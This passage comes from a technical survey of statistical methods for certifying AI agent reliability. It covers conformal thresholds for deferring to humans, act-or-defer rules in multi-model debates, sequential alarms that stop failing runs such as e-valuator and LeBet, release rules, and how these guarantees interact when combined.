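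In tasks with several steps, each action affects what the robot faces next, so the individual steps are not exchangeable, though whole tasks still are. For each past task, Ren and colleagues therefore take the lowest score that the right action received at any step, and they use these minimums to set one threshold for all steps. In a sorting task with a target of 75%, the robot had the right plan 76% of the time, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

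### A certificate for agents behind an API

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) applies the same rule to systems that return only text. The method samples ten answers to each question, groups equivalent answers and ranks the groups by frequency. For each labelled question, it records the rank of the first acceptable answer. If the order-statistic rule gives a threshold of 2, the set for a new question contains the two most common answers.

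When the right answer never appears in the samples, no set of sampled answers can contain it. Mouzouni therefore adds a "none of these" entry to the end of each ranking. With probability at least 90%, the set then contains either an acceptable answer or this entry. This guarantee holds for any system, including one that is always wrong.

For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the threshold was 1, and the most common answer was right on 95.6% of test questions. On MMLU, the threshold was 2, and the sets contained the right answer only 83.8% of the time. The warnings made up the difference, but they were not informative. When all ten answers agree, the warning ranks second, so a threshold of 2 always includes it. The warning appeared on 72% to 90% of questions in the three benchmarks with this threshold, and a controller that deferred at every warning would defer on exactly the questions where the model was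 unanimous.

Mouzouni also reports a simpler figure, the reliability level, which estimates how often the most common answer is acceptable. It ranges from 66.5% for GPT-4.1 nano on MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The binomial method turns each estimate into a lower limit. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the estimate is 94.6% and the lower limit is about 93% at 95% confidence. This lower limit is probably the more useful certificate for a developer, although it applies to an agent that answers every question.

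All these methods depend on correct labels, and labels from a language model are a poor substitute. When GPT-4.1 graded its own answers, it marked as correct 86% of the wrong ones on MMLU and 93% of the programs that failed their tests. GPT-4.1 also supplied the labels on TruthfulQA, so the 96.8% is based on its grading of its own answers.

### Averages and groups

An average can hide large differences, as it did between billing and refund law, so ideally the guarantee would hold for each task separately. Barber, Candès and colleagues explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) that no useful method can do this without assumptions about the data. If no two tasks are exactly alike, the labelled tasks cannot rule out that a particular new one is an exception. For numerical predictions, a method that guarantees coverage for every individual case must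 give intervals of infinite average length. The equivalent for an agent is to defer nearly every task.

Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker guarantee, for every group that makes up at least a certain share of cases. A crude way to achieve it is to set a much stricter limit on the overall miss rate. For example, keeping the overall rate below 0.5% keeps the rate below 10% in every group with at least 5% of the tasks, because a single such group above 10% would push the overall rate above 0.5%. They prove that, without further assumptions, no method does substantially better.

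The impossibility result concerns all possible groups at once. If the developer names a few groups in advance, each can have its own threshold, and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) pursues this approach for models that may abstain. (Groups can also depend on the state of a run, such as how far a debate between models has progressed.)

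In the customer-service example, 20 of the 400 billing answers and 70 of the 200 refund-law answers were wrong. With the 5% chance of being misled divided equally between the two groups, the upper limits on the error rate are about 7.6% for billing and 42% for refund law. If the company accepts an error rate of up to 10%, it can let the agent answer billing questions and defer those about refund law. It could not have seen this difference between the groups from the single limit of 17.6%.

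Certifying each group separately requires more labels. To certify an error rate of at most 1% in each of 20 groups, with 95% confidence that all 20 certificates are right, the developer needs 597 error-free tasks per group, or 11,940 in total, compared with 299 for one overall certificate.

### When the tasks change

The bound can fail even if the agent gets no worse at any type of question. Suppose refund law's share of the answers sent grows from a third to a half. If the error rates stay at 5% for billing and 35% for refund law, the overall rate rises from 15% to 20%, above the certified limit of 17.6%. Separate limits for the two groups would still hold after this change, but not if a new billing system made the old answers wrong.

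Mouzouni lists other ways exchangeability can fail. Someone may have picked the calibration questions by hand, the provider may update the model, or an adversary may choose questions after seeing the calibration set. Company records can have a similar bias if staff learn the outcome mainly when a customer complains. A random sample of all the answers sent avoids this bias.

When only the mix of tasks has changed, the developer can reweight the past tasks to match the new mix, but Uddin and colleagues warn that estimating the weights adds uncertainty. Reweighting can't help with questions about a product that did not exist when the company collected its labels, so the agent should defer those questions until there are enough new labels.

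## Acting or deferring during a debate between models

A certificate for a single threshold limits the average error rate over all the tasks that pass it, so the agent may do much worse on some of them. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) try to use past tasks that went similarly to bound the chance of being right on the current task. Their system gives a multiple-choice question to three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The models answer, read one another's answers and answer again, for up to four rounds. After each round, a controller computes a lower bound on the chance that the leading answer is right, and acts on that answer if the bound reaches a threshold. If the bound never reaches the threshold, the controller passes the question to a person.

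### Stopping when the models agree

A simpler rule would be to act as soon as all three models agree. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with several of the same authors, tested the same three models on 4,158 questions. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of them, and in 469 of those cases (23.9%) they later agreed on a wrong answer.

The system in that paper built a conformal set after each round and acted once the set contained a single answer. The coverage guarantee holds for a round chosen in advance, but not for one chosen by looking at the sets. Suppose the sets miss the right answer on 5% of questions in each of four rounds. If the misses fall on different questions, 20% of questions have a set that misses the right answer in some round, and the controller may stop in that round. A system that can stop after any round needs a bound that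 holds for all rounds at once.

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) uses Wald's sequential test to decide when to stop a debate. A judge model scores the agreement after each round, and the debate stops when the scores favour "converged" or "not converged" strongly enough. The test's error limits assume that the scores are independent draws from one of two known distributions, which Morandi estimated from 40 questions per benchmark. On school arithmetic, debates stopped after 1.01 rounds on average, with 97.0% accuracy compared with 99.0% for five rounds. On MMLU, the judge gave nearly the same scores to agreement on right and wrong answers, and 99.5% of debates ran to the limit of eight rounds. The calibration questions were enough to reveal that problem, but some of the assumptions behind the local bound are harder to check.

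### Building the bound

The controller averages the three models' probabilities for each option and keeps two numbers, the highest average and its lead over the second highest. If the top two options average 0.90 and 0.06, the summary of the debate is (0.90, 0.84). The controller then converts each number to its rank among past debates, on a scale from 0 to 1. (An appendix defines the average as a share of votes, but three votes allow only three different summaries, and the published measurements distinguish many more.)

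To calibrate the system, the developer runs all four rounds on past questions with known answers. After each round, the developer records the summary and whether the leading answer was right. For a new debate, the controller finds the k past debates with the closest summaries at the same round. The starting estimate, q̂, is the share of those debates in which the leading answer was right at that round.

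This estimate can be too high because the neighbours are similar to the new debate but not identical, so the controller subtracts an allowance b. To calculate b, the developer sets aside a fifth of the past debates and fits a smooth curve to them, which predicts the success rate from the summary. The allowance is the largest difference in predicted success between any two set-aside debates that are no further apart than the new debate and its furthest neighbour.

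The neighbours may also have done well by luck. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that luck raises the share by more than √(ln(1/p)/(2k)) is at most p, so the controller subtracts that amount too.

It repeats the calculation for 128, 256 and 512 neighbours and keeps the highest result. Over four rounds this makes 12 bounds, and any of them could be too high. Wang and colleagues therefore use a union bound, which divides δ equally among them as the Bonferroni correction does. This gives

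L = the largest, over k, of q̂ − b − √(ln(12/δ)/(2k)).

Suppose δ is 0.03 and a new debate has these invented neighbours:

| Neighbours | Right | Share right | Allowance for differences | Allowance for luck | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 126 | 0.984 | 0.030 | 0.153 | 0.801 |
| 256 | 251 | 0.980 | 0.050 | 0.108 | 0.822 |
| 512 | 488 | 0.953 | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.797 |

The bound is 0.822, so the system acts if the threshold is 0.80. If the threshold is 0.90, it holds another round, or defers if this was the fourth.

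### The theorem and its assumptions

If the threshold is 1 − α, the theorem states that

wrong-action rate ≤ δ + α + ε.

δ covers the chance that any of the 12 bounds is too high. If none is, at least a fraction 1 − α of the debates with the same summary as the one that passed have the right answer, and α covers the remaining errors. ε covers information that the summary leaves out. A developer chooses a total budget β for wrong actions, from which Wang and colleagues reserve 0.03 for δ and 0.02 for ε. A budget of 0.15 therefore leaves α = 0.10, which gives a threshold of 1 − α = 0.90.

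The proof makes four assumptions:

1. Past and new questions are independent draws from the same distribution. Rounds within a debate may depend on each other in any way.
2. The summary and the leading answer use only the debate so far.
3. The allowance b is at least as large as the real difference between the new debate's success rate and its neighbours' average.
4. Where the system might act, knowing the whole debate never lowers the chance of success by more than ε compared with knowing only the summary.

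A developer can verify from the code that the summary uses only the debate so far. Sampling the past questions at random supports the assumption about their distribution, and a developer can use new labelled questions to detect later changes in that distribution. Like other guarantees based on labelled data, this one covers only the models used for calibration.

Data alone cannot confirm that b is large enough. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that if an interval for the success probability is valid for every distribution, it must also contain the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) with the same guaranteed frequency, provided no two cases are exactly alike. Suppose every answer has a 90% chance of being right and the lower bound may fail 3% of the time. The interval contains a wrong answer's outcome, 0, only if the lower bound is 0.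 Since 10% of answers are wrong, the bound can be above zero on at most 30% of tasks (0.03/0.10), however many past debates the developer collects. A useful bound therefore has to assume that similar debates have similar success rates.

Wang and colleagues tested this assumption by doubling b. With a budget of 0.15, the share of tasks the system acted on fell only from 29.8% to 27.8% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, so an error of that size in b would have changed few decisions. The result doesn't show that b was already large enough, although they take it as confirmation. At a threshold of 0.90, the system can act only where b is below about 0.024, so doubling it makes little difference whatever the true value is. Their appendix gives a sufficient condition for b to be large enough, but it holds only if two error terms that can't be negative are both zero.

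A more basic problem is that the assumption about the summary is too strong. The text of a debate normally reveals the question, and each question has one right answer, so given the whole text, the chance that the leading answer is right is either 0 or 1. Taken literally, the assumption then fails every time the system acts on a wrong answer with a promising summary. A weaker assumption would be enough for the proof. The controller's decisions depend only on the summaries, so ε only needs to bound how much the summaries from earlier rounds would change the chance that the leading answer is right, given the current summary. Earlier summaries can matter because the debates that reach round three are those that failed to pass in rounds one and two. A system that always decided after the same round would not need ε.

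To check for lost information, Wang and colleagues compared predictions from the two-number summary with predictions from four numbers. In the debates the system acted on, the largest gap was 0.021, slightly above the 0.02 they had reserved. The two extra numbers were the entropy, which measures how spread out the averages are, and the second-highest average, which is just the highest minus the lead. The check could not test whether the question's subject or the course of the debate mattered. Wang and colleagues say that it can refute the assumption but cannot verify it.

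They also prove that if an assumption about b or ε fails with some probability, the bound rises by that probability. For example, if b is too small in 4% of debates, a bound of 0.15 becomes 0.19. This is better than losing the guarantee, but a developer can't calculate the new bound without knowing how often b is too small. And if the assumption about the summary fails at every wrong action, the correction adds the wrong-action rate to the bound on that rate.

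### Results on six benchmarks

Wang and colleagues calibrated on half of each benchmark, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over ten random splits. In the table, the final error rate is the share of all questions that the models get wrong after four rounds. The threshold is 1.05 minus the budget.

| Benchmark | Final error rate | Budget | Threshold | Acted on | Accuracy when acting | Wrong-action rate |
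|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 0.72 | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 0.83 | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 0.67 | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 0.28 | 53.3% | 82.5% | 9.4% |
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 0.74 | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 0.29 | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% |

The system picks out better answers. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, it acted on 28% of the questions and got 11% of those wrong, less than half the final error rate.

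Acting only when the highest average probability passes a threshold works about as well as Wang and colleagues' system. They tuned the threshold on the training half of four benchmarks so that it acted about as often as their system. Its accuracy when acting was within 0.4 percentage points of the system's on all four. A small trained classifier, tuned in the same way, did 1.6 points better on LogiQA.

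One likely reason is that the neighbourhoods are not very local. BIG-Bench Hard has about 958 past debates to search, so 512 neighbours are more than half of them. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has about 218, and even the smallest neighbourhood includes 59% of them. On MMLU-Pro, at a budget of 0.15, reducing the past debates from 5,319 to 1,329 cut the share of tasks acted on from 26.8% to 0.1%.

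### Budgets larger than the error rate

On all six benchmarks, the budget is larger than the final error rate. On LogiQA, a system that acted on every final answer would be wrong 24% of the time, which is below the budget of 31%. The theorem's guarantee there is therefore weaker than the result a developer could get by switching the controller off. Wang and colleagues also tested conformal risk control, a standard method, with the same LogiQA budget. It acted on every question and was wrong on 25.6%, which is also within the budget.

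A system can also stay within a limit on wrong actions by acting rarely. On LogiQA the system acted on 27.9% of questions, so it would have stayed within a 31% limit even if every action had been wrong. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) therefore also requires a minimum action rate. If wrong actions are limited to 10% of all tasks and the system acts on at least half the tasks, at most 20% of its actions can be wrong.

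Wang and colleagues' proof gives a tighter limit on that error rate, α + ε + δ/p, where p is the share of tasks the system acts on. For LogiQA, this limit is 0.26 + 0.02 + 0.03/0.279, or about 39%. The observed rate was 11%, and it would be 24% if the system acted on every task.

A system needs to defer tasks only if its target error rate is below the rate it would have without deferring. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the minimum share of tasks it must defer when the target limits errors among answered tasks. To reduce an error rate of μ to α, a system must defer at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its tasks, even if it can tell exactly which answers are wrong. Reducing the error rate on LogiQA from 24% to 10% would require deferring at least about 16% of tasks.

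### The same budget for every benchmark

In an appendix, all the benchmarks share one budget. With that budget at 0.10, the system never acted on any of the four benchmarks reported. It could not have acted, because even if all 512 neighbours are right and b is zero, the formula's allowance for luck keeps the bound at or below 0.924, and a budget of 0.10 requires 0.95. With these settings, the system cannot act on any budget below about 12.6%. Reaching 0.95 would take about 1,200 neighbours, all of them right, with b still zero.

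With the budget fixed at 0.15, the system acted on 74.9% of BIG-Bench Hard questions with 98.5% accuracy, but the final error rate there is only 8.3%, which is below the budget. On MMLU-Pro, it acted on 29.8% of questions with 98.0% accuracy, and the final error rate is 15.7%. MMLU-Pro is the only benchmark where the system acted with a fixed budget below the final error rate, and the margin is 0.7 percentage points. The limit on the error rate among the questions it acted on is still about 22%, compared with an observed 2%.

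The result also depends heavily on ε. With the total budget still at 0.15, raising ε from 0.02 to 0.03 cut the share of MMLU-Pro questions on which the system acted from 29.8% to 8.7%, and at 0.05 it never acted.

At a budget of 0.20, the system also began to act on ARC-Challenge, where the final error rate is 4.5%. It acted on LogiQA only at 0.30, which is above that benchmark's final error rate of 24.2%. It never acted on GPQA or MuSR at budgets up to 0.30.

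### Choosing the operating point in advance

Wang and colleagues argue that their method turns a declared budget, before deployment, into a rule for acting with explicit assumptions. They do not claim that it selects better answers than a tuned threshold. Listing the assumptions is useful, since people who tune thresholds by hand rarely do so, and it made most of the criticisms above possible.

However, the main results use budgets found by a search, not declared ones. For each benchmark, the procedure tried 20 multiples of the final error rate on labelled training data and kept the one that led to the most actions with a wrong-action rate of at most 10% of the budget. Choosing the budget fixes the threshold, so this search is much like tuning a threshold for each task. The 10% target also explains the paper's headline result that the system used only 9% to 12% of its budget. On MuSR, the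 search found no acceptable budget in eight of the ten splits, so the system deferred everything in those splits. This was the main reason for the low action rate on MuSR, not a strict threshold.

A developer who wants a guaranteed operating point can get a much tighter guarantee from the plain threshold. On MMLU-Pro, the threshold acted on 71.4% of the test questions, with a wrong-action rate of 4.45%. For one test half of 4,156 questions, the binomial method gives an upper limit on that rate of about 5% with 95% confidence, compared with the budget of 38%. The limit applies only to the average over all questions, but it requires no assumption about neighbours or summaries.

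## Alarms that stop a failing run

The rules in the previous sections determine whether to act on an answer the agent already has. An agent that works for hundreds of steps may use most of its budget before it has one, so developers also want an alarm that stops a run once it looks likely to fail. A better alarm than a fixed step limit, which depends only on the run's length, uses what has happened so far. The usual guarantee limits the false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs that would have succeeded but were stopped by the alarm.

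*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) builds such an alarm from a verifier's scores. A verifier is a program or model that scores the run after each step, such as a language model that estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. The guarantee holds even if these scores are inaccurate.

### Why repeated checks break an ordinary test

An alarm that checks the score after every step has many chances to go off by mistake, a problem that also arises when a developer tests many thresholds on the same data. If 5% of successful runs fall below the alarm's threshold at any given step, and the scores are independent across steps, the false-alarm rate is about 34% after eight checks and 92% after 50. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, prove more generally that if every check has at least some fixed chance of a false result, whatever the earlier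 checks showed, a false result is certain to occur eventually.

The Bonferroni correction would restore the limit, but with eight steps each check could then flag only about 0.6% of successful runs, so the alarm would miss many failing ones.

### A bet against the run

E-valuator adds up the evidence from all the steps instead. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each score is either low or high, independently of the others. In runs that succeed, 30% of the scores are low. In runs that fail, 60% are. A low score is twice as likely in a failing run, so it doubles the evidence for failure. A high score multiplies the evidence by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. In general, the evidence after t steps is the likelihood ratio

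M_t = p₀(s₁, …, s_t) / p₁(s₁, …, s_t),

where p₀ is the probability of those scores among failing runs and p₁ is their probability among successful ones.

We can read M_t as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on failure at every step. If the run is going to succeed, the gambler's money doubles with probability 0.3 and shrinks to 4/7 of its value with probability 0.7. The average multiplier is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 1, so the gambler's expected profit is zero.

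By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the game lasts. To see why, take α = 5% and suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20. Stopping early can't make a fair game profitable, so the average final wealth is at most the starting $1. At most 5% of successful runs can therefore reach $20, because 6% would bring the average to at least $1.20.

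For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm level is 20. Five low scores in a row raise the evidence to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the fifth triggers the alarm. If a high score came between them, the evidence after the fifth low score would be only about 18, and a sixth would be needed to trigger the alarm.

An e-process is a measure of evidence that starts at one and is not expected to grow while the hypothesis under test is true. The imaginary bet in CITE, the method for certifying a model's most common answer, is another example. The likelihood ratio is the e-process whose logarithm grows fastest on average in failing runs.

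The alarm level rises if a developer runs several tests at once. Gao's *Deadline-Valid Replay* uses the level of 20 to test whether one way of using a model beats another under a time limit. For a whole grid of comparisons, the level rises to 1,440. The highest evidence value in the study was 3.675, so none of the visible differences between methods passed even the level of 20.

### Estimating the ratio

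In practice nobody knows p₀ and p₁. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio from past runs with known outcomes. For each step they fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which predicts the chance of success g from the scores so far. If a share π of past runs succeeded, Bayes' rule gives

M_t ≈ (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

With g = 0.2 and π = 0.6, the evidence is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

An estimated ratio is not an exactly fair bet, so Ville's inequality does not apply to it. Sadhuka and colleagues used the method to predict the winners of chess games, which often last more than 50 moves. At low values of α, an alarm level of 1/α gave more false alarms than the limit allowed, which they attribute to errors in the estimated ratio.

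The developer can restore the guarantee by using successful runs that played no part in fitting the ratio. For each of these runs, the developer records the highest value that the estimated evidence reached. With 100 successful runs, a 10% limit on false alarms and 95% confidence, the alarm level is the 96th smallest of these values. This rank comes from the same binomial reasoning as the routing certificates. Each run contributes only its maximum, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how often the alarm checks the evidence.

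Under the theorem, the false-alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the held-out set, provided that the held-out successes and future ones are independent draws from the same distribution. As with the routing thresholds, the guarantee holds even if the scores are bad or the ratio is badly estimated, though bad scores make the alarm less useful. To limit false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence, the developer needs at least 59 held-out successes. With fewer, the method sets the alarm level to infinity and never stops a run.

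The guarantee passes the substitution test only trivially, because a model that is always wrong has no successful runs and so no alarm can be false. A developer who tried to calibrate the alarm on that model would have no successful runs to put in the held-out set, so the alarm level would be infinite and the agent would fail every task without triggering the alarm.

### Results, and why calibration is not enough

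Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on six datasets covering mathematics, question answering and chess. For comparison, they recalibrated the verifier's scores on past runs and raised an alarm whenever the predicted chance of success fell below α. The table gives the results on HotpotQA at α = 0.5.

| Alarm | False-alarm rate | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated verifier | 61% | 84% |
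| E-valuator, level from held-out runs | 48% | 81% |
| E-valuator, level 1/α | 21% | 62% |

Few developers would accept an alarm that may stop half of all good runs, so this comparison is mainly useful for checking whether each method stays within its limit. The level of 1/α is conservative because it is set for runs of any length, and these runs averaged only 4.7 steps.

Better calibration would not have solved the verifier's problem. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which the score is perfectly calibrated. Of 100,000 runs, 99,000 score 0.005 and 1,000 score 0.5, so 495 runs in the first group would succeed and 500 in the second. A developer who wants at most 1% false alarms might stop every run that scores below 0.01. That would stop 495 of the 995 runs that would have succeeded, a false-alarm rate of about 50%. Calibration limits the share of stopped runs that would have succeeded,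 which is 0.5% here. The false-alarm rate is instead the share of would-be successes that are stopped, and it also depends on how rare success is.

The token savings from e-valuator were modest. On MATH, a set of competition problems, stopping the runs it flagged kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy and used a little over 80% of the tokens. Stopping runs based on the verifier's scores alone used more than 95% of the tokens to keep the same accuracy. Skipping problems at random to save as many tokens as e-valuator did would keep a little over 80% of the accuracy, so e-valuator's advantage over random skipping was only a few percentage points.

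### One calibrated threshold

The held-out procedure works for any score, so a developer can apply it directly to the verifier's score, without the likelihood ratio. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests this simpler design. Its alarm goes off the first time the score drops below a fixed threshold, so whether a run is flagged depends only on its lowest score. Suppose the developer has 99 past successes and wants an average false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The right threshold is the highest one that flags no more than four of them, because (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 5%. A stricter version limits the false-alarm rate for most calibration sets, not just on average across them.

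They compared these thresholds with e-valuator on mathematics problems and two sets of harmful exchanges with language models. The strict threshold and e-valuator with a held-out level caught similar shares of wrong mathematical solutions. On the harmful exchanges, each approach did better on one of the two sets. E-valuator with a level of 1/α exceeded its limit at 5% and 10% when Mistral 7B was solving the problems, which is further evidence against relying on Ville's inequality with an estimated ratio.

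It is less clear which method raises the alarm sooner. Schirmer and colleagues found that the thresholds flagged wrong solutions after about half the run, earlier than e-valuator did. Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite on most of their datasets. On HotpotQA at α = 0.4, e-valuator took 3.2 steps on average to flag a failing run, while a held-out threshold on the verifier's score took 4.3. The simple threshold seems a sensible first choice because it needs no model of the scores at each step.

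The choice of score made a larger difference. With false alarms near 30%, the alarm caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions when it used a verifier trained to judge mathematical steps, and about half when it used Mistral's own token probabilities. A score that ranks runs well overall can still be of little use for early alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a system called PrefixGuard, for which strong ranking on four agent benchmarks did not ensure useful first alerts at low false-alarm rates.

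### LeBet's and/or rules

Chen and colleagues' method, LeBet ("Learn then Bet"), learns readable rules from the events in past runs and uses no verifier. It starts from a list of yes-or-no facts, such as "the current tool call failed" and "the agent has taken this action before". A rule joins one or more facts with "and", for example "repeated action and tool failure". The monitor combines several rules and fires at any step where at least one is true.

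A successful run may also contain a few failed calls, so one firing is weak evidence. LeBet therefore bets on how often the monitor fires. Let X_s be 1 if it fires at step s and 0 if it does not. The evidence is

E_t = ∏ exp(λX_s) / (1 − p + p·exp(λ)), multiplied over steps s = 1, …, t.

Here p is a reference rate of firing and λ sets the size of the bet. In the published test, p was 0.78 and λ was about 0.328, so each firing multiplied the evidence by 1.066 and each step without one multiplied it by 0.768. If the monitor fires 78% of the time, the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. With α = 0.01, the alarm level was 100. Even if the monitor fires at every step, the evidence doesn't reach that level until step 73, so the alarm could not stop any run earlier.

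Chen and colleagues set the reference rate at 78%, the midpoint of two figures from the training runs. From step 50 onwards, the share of steps with a firing never rose above 68% in at least 31 of the 34 successful runs, and never fell below 88% in at least 59 of the 146 failing runs.

Their theorem limits both false alarms and missed failures, and it has two main assumptions. The first is that past successes are exchangeable with future successes, and past failures with future failures. The second is stability, which means that if the developer replaced some training runs with others that had the same outcome and learned the rules again, the monitor's expected firing rate would change little on most runs. Stability allows Chen and colleagues to learn the rules and calibrate the bet on the same runs, without a held-out set.

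AI agents wrote the formal proofs in Lean, and a separate program confirmed that the proofs established the intended statements without extra assumptions. Lean can't confirm that real coding runs satisfy the stability condition. The limit on false alarms also depends on the number of successful runs available to learn from. With 34, the paper's simplified formula gives a limit of about 35%, with 90% confidence, even if relearning the rules never changed the monitor's behaviour.

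Chen and colleagues tested LeBet on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, with an agent based on the small model Ministral 3 8B. They used 180 tasks for learning and 120 for evaluation. The final monitor had seven rules, chosen from combinations of 5,356 facts.

| Evaluation runs | Without the alarm | With the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs that continue | 22 | 19 |
| Failing runs that continue | 98 | 69 |
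| Share of continuing runs that succeed | 18.33% | 21.59% |
| Tokens saved | – | 34.46% |

The alarm stopped three of the 22 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of 13.64%. This is consistent with α = 0.01, because α covers only the error from betting, and the theorem adds another term for errors in learning the rules. With only 22 successes, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 35%. The alarm was still worth using, because skipping a random 34% of the tasks would have lost about seven or eight solutions instead of three.

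Readable rules help a developer see why an alarm went off, though the explanation may be unsatisfying. In one stopped run, the agent kept retrying an edit even though the text to be replaced could not be found. In another, the agent changed a default file permission and would have succeeded if it had not been stopped. The monitor fired at all 73 steps of both runs, so the evidence was identical throughout. One rule that kept firing in the second run requires fewer than two repeated actions in the first 50 steps, which is not an obvious sign of trouble.

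### Failures among the runs that continue

A low false-alarm rate doesn't mean the runs without an alarm are likely to succeed. Suppose 30% of runs fail, and an alarm catches 60% of those with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of 1,000 runs, 300 would fail, and the alarm would stop 180 of them. It would also stop 35 of the 700 good runs. That leaves 785 runs, of which 120 fail, or about 15%. If the tasks become harder and half of all runs fail, the failure rate among the remaining runs rises to about 30%, although the alarm's two rates haven't changed. In the LeBet test, 78% of the runs that continued still failed.

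A developer can limit missed failures instead. Schirmer and colleagues do this by calibrating on failing runs and choosing the lowest threshold that misses no more than the allowed share. In the example with 30% failures, a limit of 10% would let at most 30 failing runs continue on average. But this method no longer limits false alarms. If the alarm stopped 40% of good runs, it would stop 280 of them, and about 7% of the 450 remaining runs would fail. How low both error rates can be kept depends on how well the score separates failing runs from good ones.

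These rates apply to an alarm that ends the run. Restarting flagged runs changes which runs the agent produces, and Sadhuka and colleagues warn that this may break their assumptions.

### Releasing a result only on strong evidence

With an alarm, the agent delivers its result unless there is enough evidence of failure. Cho and Sun reverse this default. Their controller withholds the result until there is enough evidence that the system can solve the task, and gives up if the evidence does not arrive in time. Their theorem limits the chance of releasing a result for a task the system cannot solve.

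The test of the design used short Python problems, for which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote ten programs one after another. The controller scored each program by the share of 30 visible tests it passed, and 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was correct. The controller's task is difficult because wrong programs often pass most of the visible tests.

The controller therefore compares each score with a pool of hard negatives, which are wrong programs from earlier tasks that scored well. If the pool contains n programs and m of them score at least as high as the new one, the new program gets the p-value (m + 1)/(n + 1). The pool had 170 programs, and 24 of them had passed all the visible tests, so even a perfect score gave a p-value of 25/171, or about 0.146, which is weak evidence on its own. The controller converts each p-value into a betting score, which is larger for smaller p-values,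 and multiplies these scores as before. With α = 0.10, it releases a program when the product reaches 10.

In one task, the first program was wrong and the later ones were correct. Each perfect score multiplied the evidence by about 1.56, and the controller released a correct program at step seven. The table compares this method with two common stopping rules. The entropy rule releases a program when the model's token probabilities show little uncertainty, and the stability rule releases one when the visible score is high and has stopped changing.

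| Rule | Released, no right program (30 tasks) | Released, some right program (148 tasks) | Wrong among the releases in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated evidence, α = 0.10 | 0% | 77.0% | 0% |
| Accumulated evidence, α = 0.05 | 0% | 74.3% | 0.9% |
| Entropy | 76.7% | 78.4% | 12.1% |
| Stability | 23.3% | 93.2% | 2.9% |

Zero releases on 30 tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result supports the 10% limit but provides little evidence about the 5% limit.

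If the system cannot solve 300 of the 1,000 tasks, then with α = 0.05 it would release results on at most 15 of those 300 on average. If it also released results on 74.3% of the other 700, as in the test, at most 2.8% of the 535 released results would come from unsolvable tasks. The alarm in the earlier example let through 785 results, 15% of them wrong. The release rule's theorem does not limit the number of wrong programs released on tasks the system can solve, which depends on the model and the tests.

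The guarantee also needs the strong assumption that, on an unsolvable task, a high score is no more likely at any step than in the pool, whatever happened at earlier steps. Agents that repeat their mistakes violate this assumption. On one of the 30 tasks without a right program, the visible score was 29 out of 30 at all ten steps. Each step multiplied the evidence by about 1.185, so it ended at 5.5. The controller withheld the program only because the run was limited to ten steps. If the same score had continued, the controller would have released a wrong program at step 14. If a model always wrote a wrong program that passed all 30 visible tests, the controller would release it at step six. Counting each distinct program only once would reduce this risk but also delay the release of right programs, since the model repeats those too.

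## Combining the guarantees in one policy

An agent in production usually needs several of these rules at once. The customer-service agent might have a limit of eight model calls, the payment monitor, a calibrated threshold for sending answers, and an alarm that ends runs likely to fail. Each rule can have a correct proof, but some of the proofs no longer apply once the developer adds the other rules.

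### What each rule does to the others

The step limit and the payment rule keep their guarantees because their proofs cover every possible sequence of model outputs, including runs that an alarm cuts short. The two guarantees also hold together, so no run exceeds eight calls or contains an unapproved payment. The only condition is that the new code does not change the counter or the set of approvals. An alarm that restarted the run with the counter at zero would break the step limit.

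The statistical guarantees are more fragile, because they are averages over a group of tasks and another rule can change the group. With its original threshold of 0.9, the agent sent 600 answers in 1,000 tasks, and 90 were wrong. Suppose the developer adds an alarm that ends a run and defers the task. The alarm can't add wrong answers, so the wrong-action rate stays at or below 9%, but the error rate among tasks where the agent acts can rise. If the alarm stops 60 runs that would have sent right answers and none that would have sent wrong ones, 90 of the remaining 540 answers are wrong, which raises that error rate from 15% to 16.7%.

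The alarm's own guarantee can fail in the same way. Suppose the alarm stops 35 of the 700 runs that would have succeeded, a false-alarm rate of 5%. The company then gives the 350 easiest of those tasks to a cheaper agent. If all the false alarms were on the 350 harder tasks that remain, the same alarm now has a false-alarm rate of 35 in 350, or 10%.

### Retries against an imperfect filter

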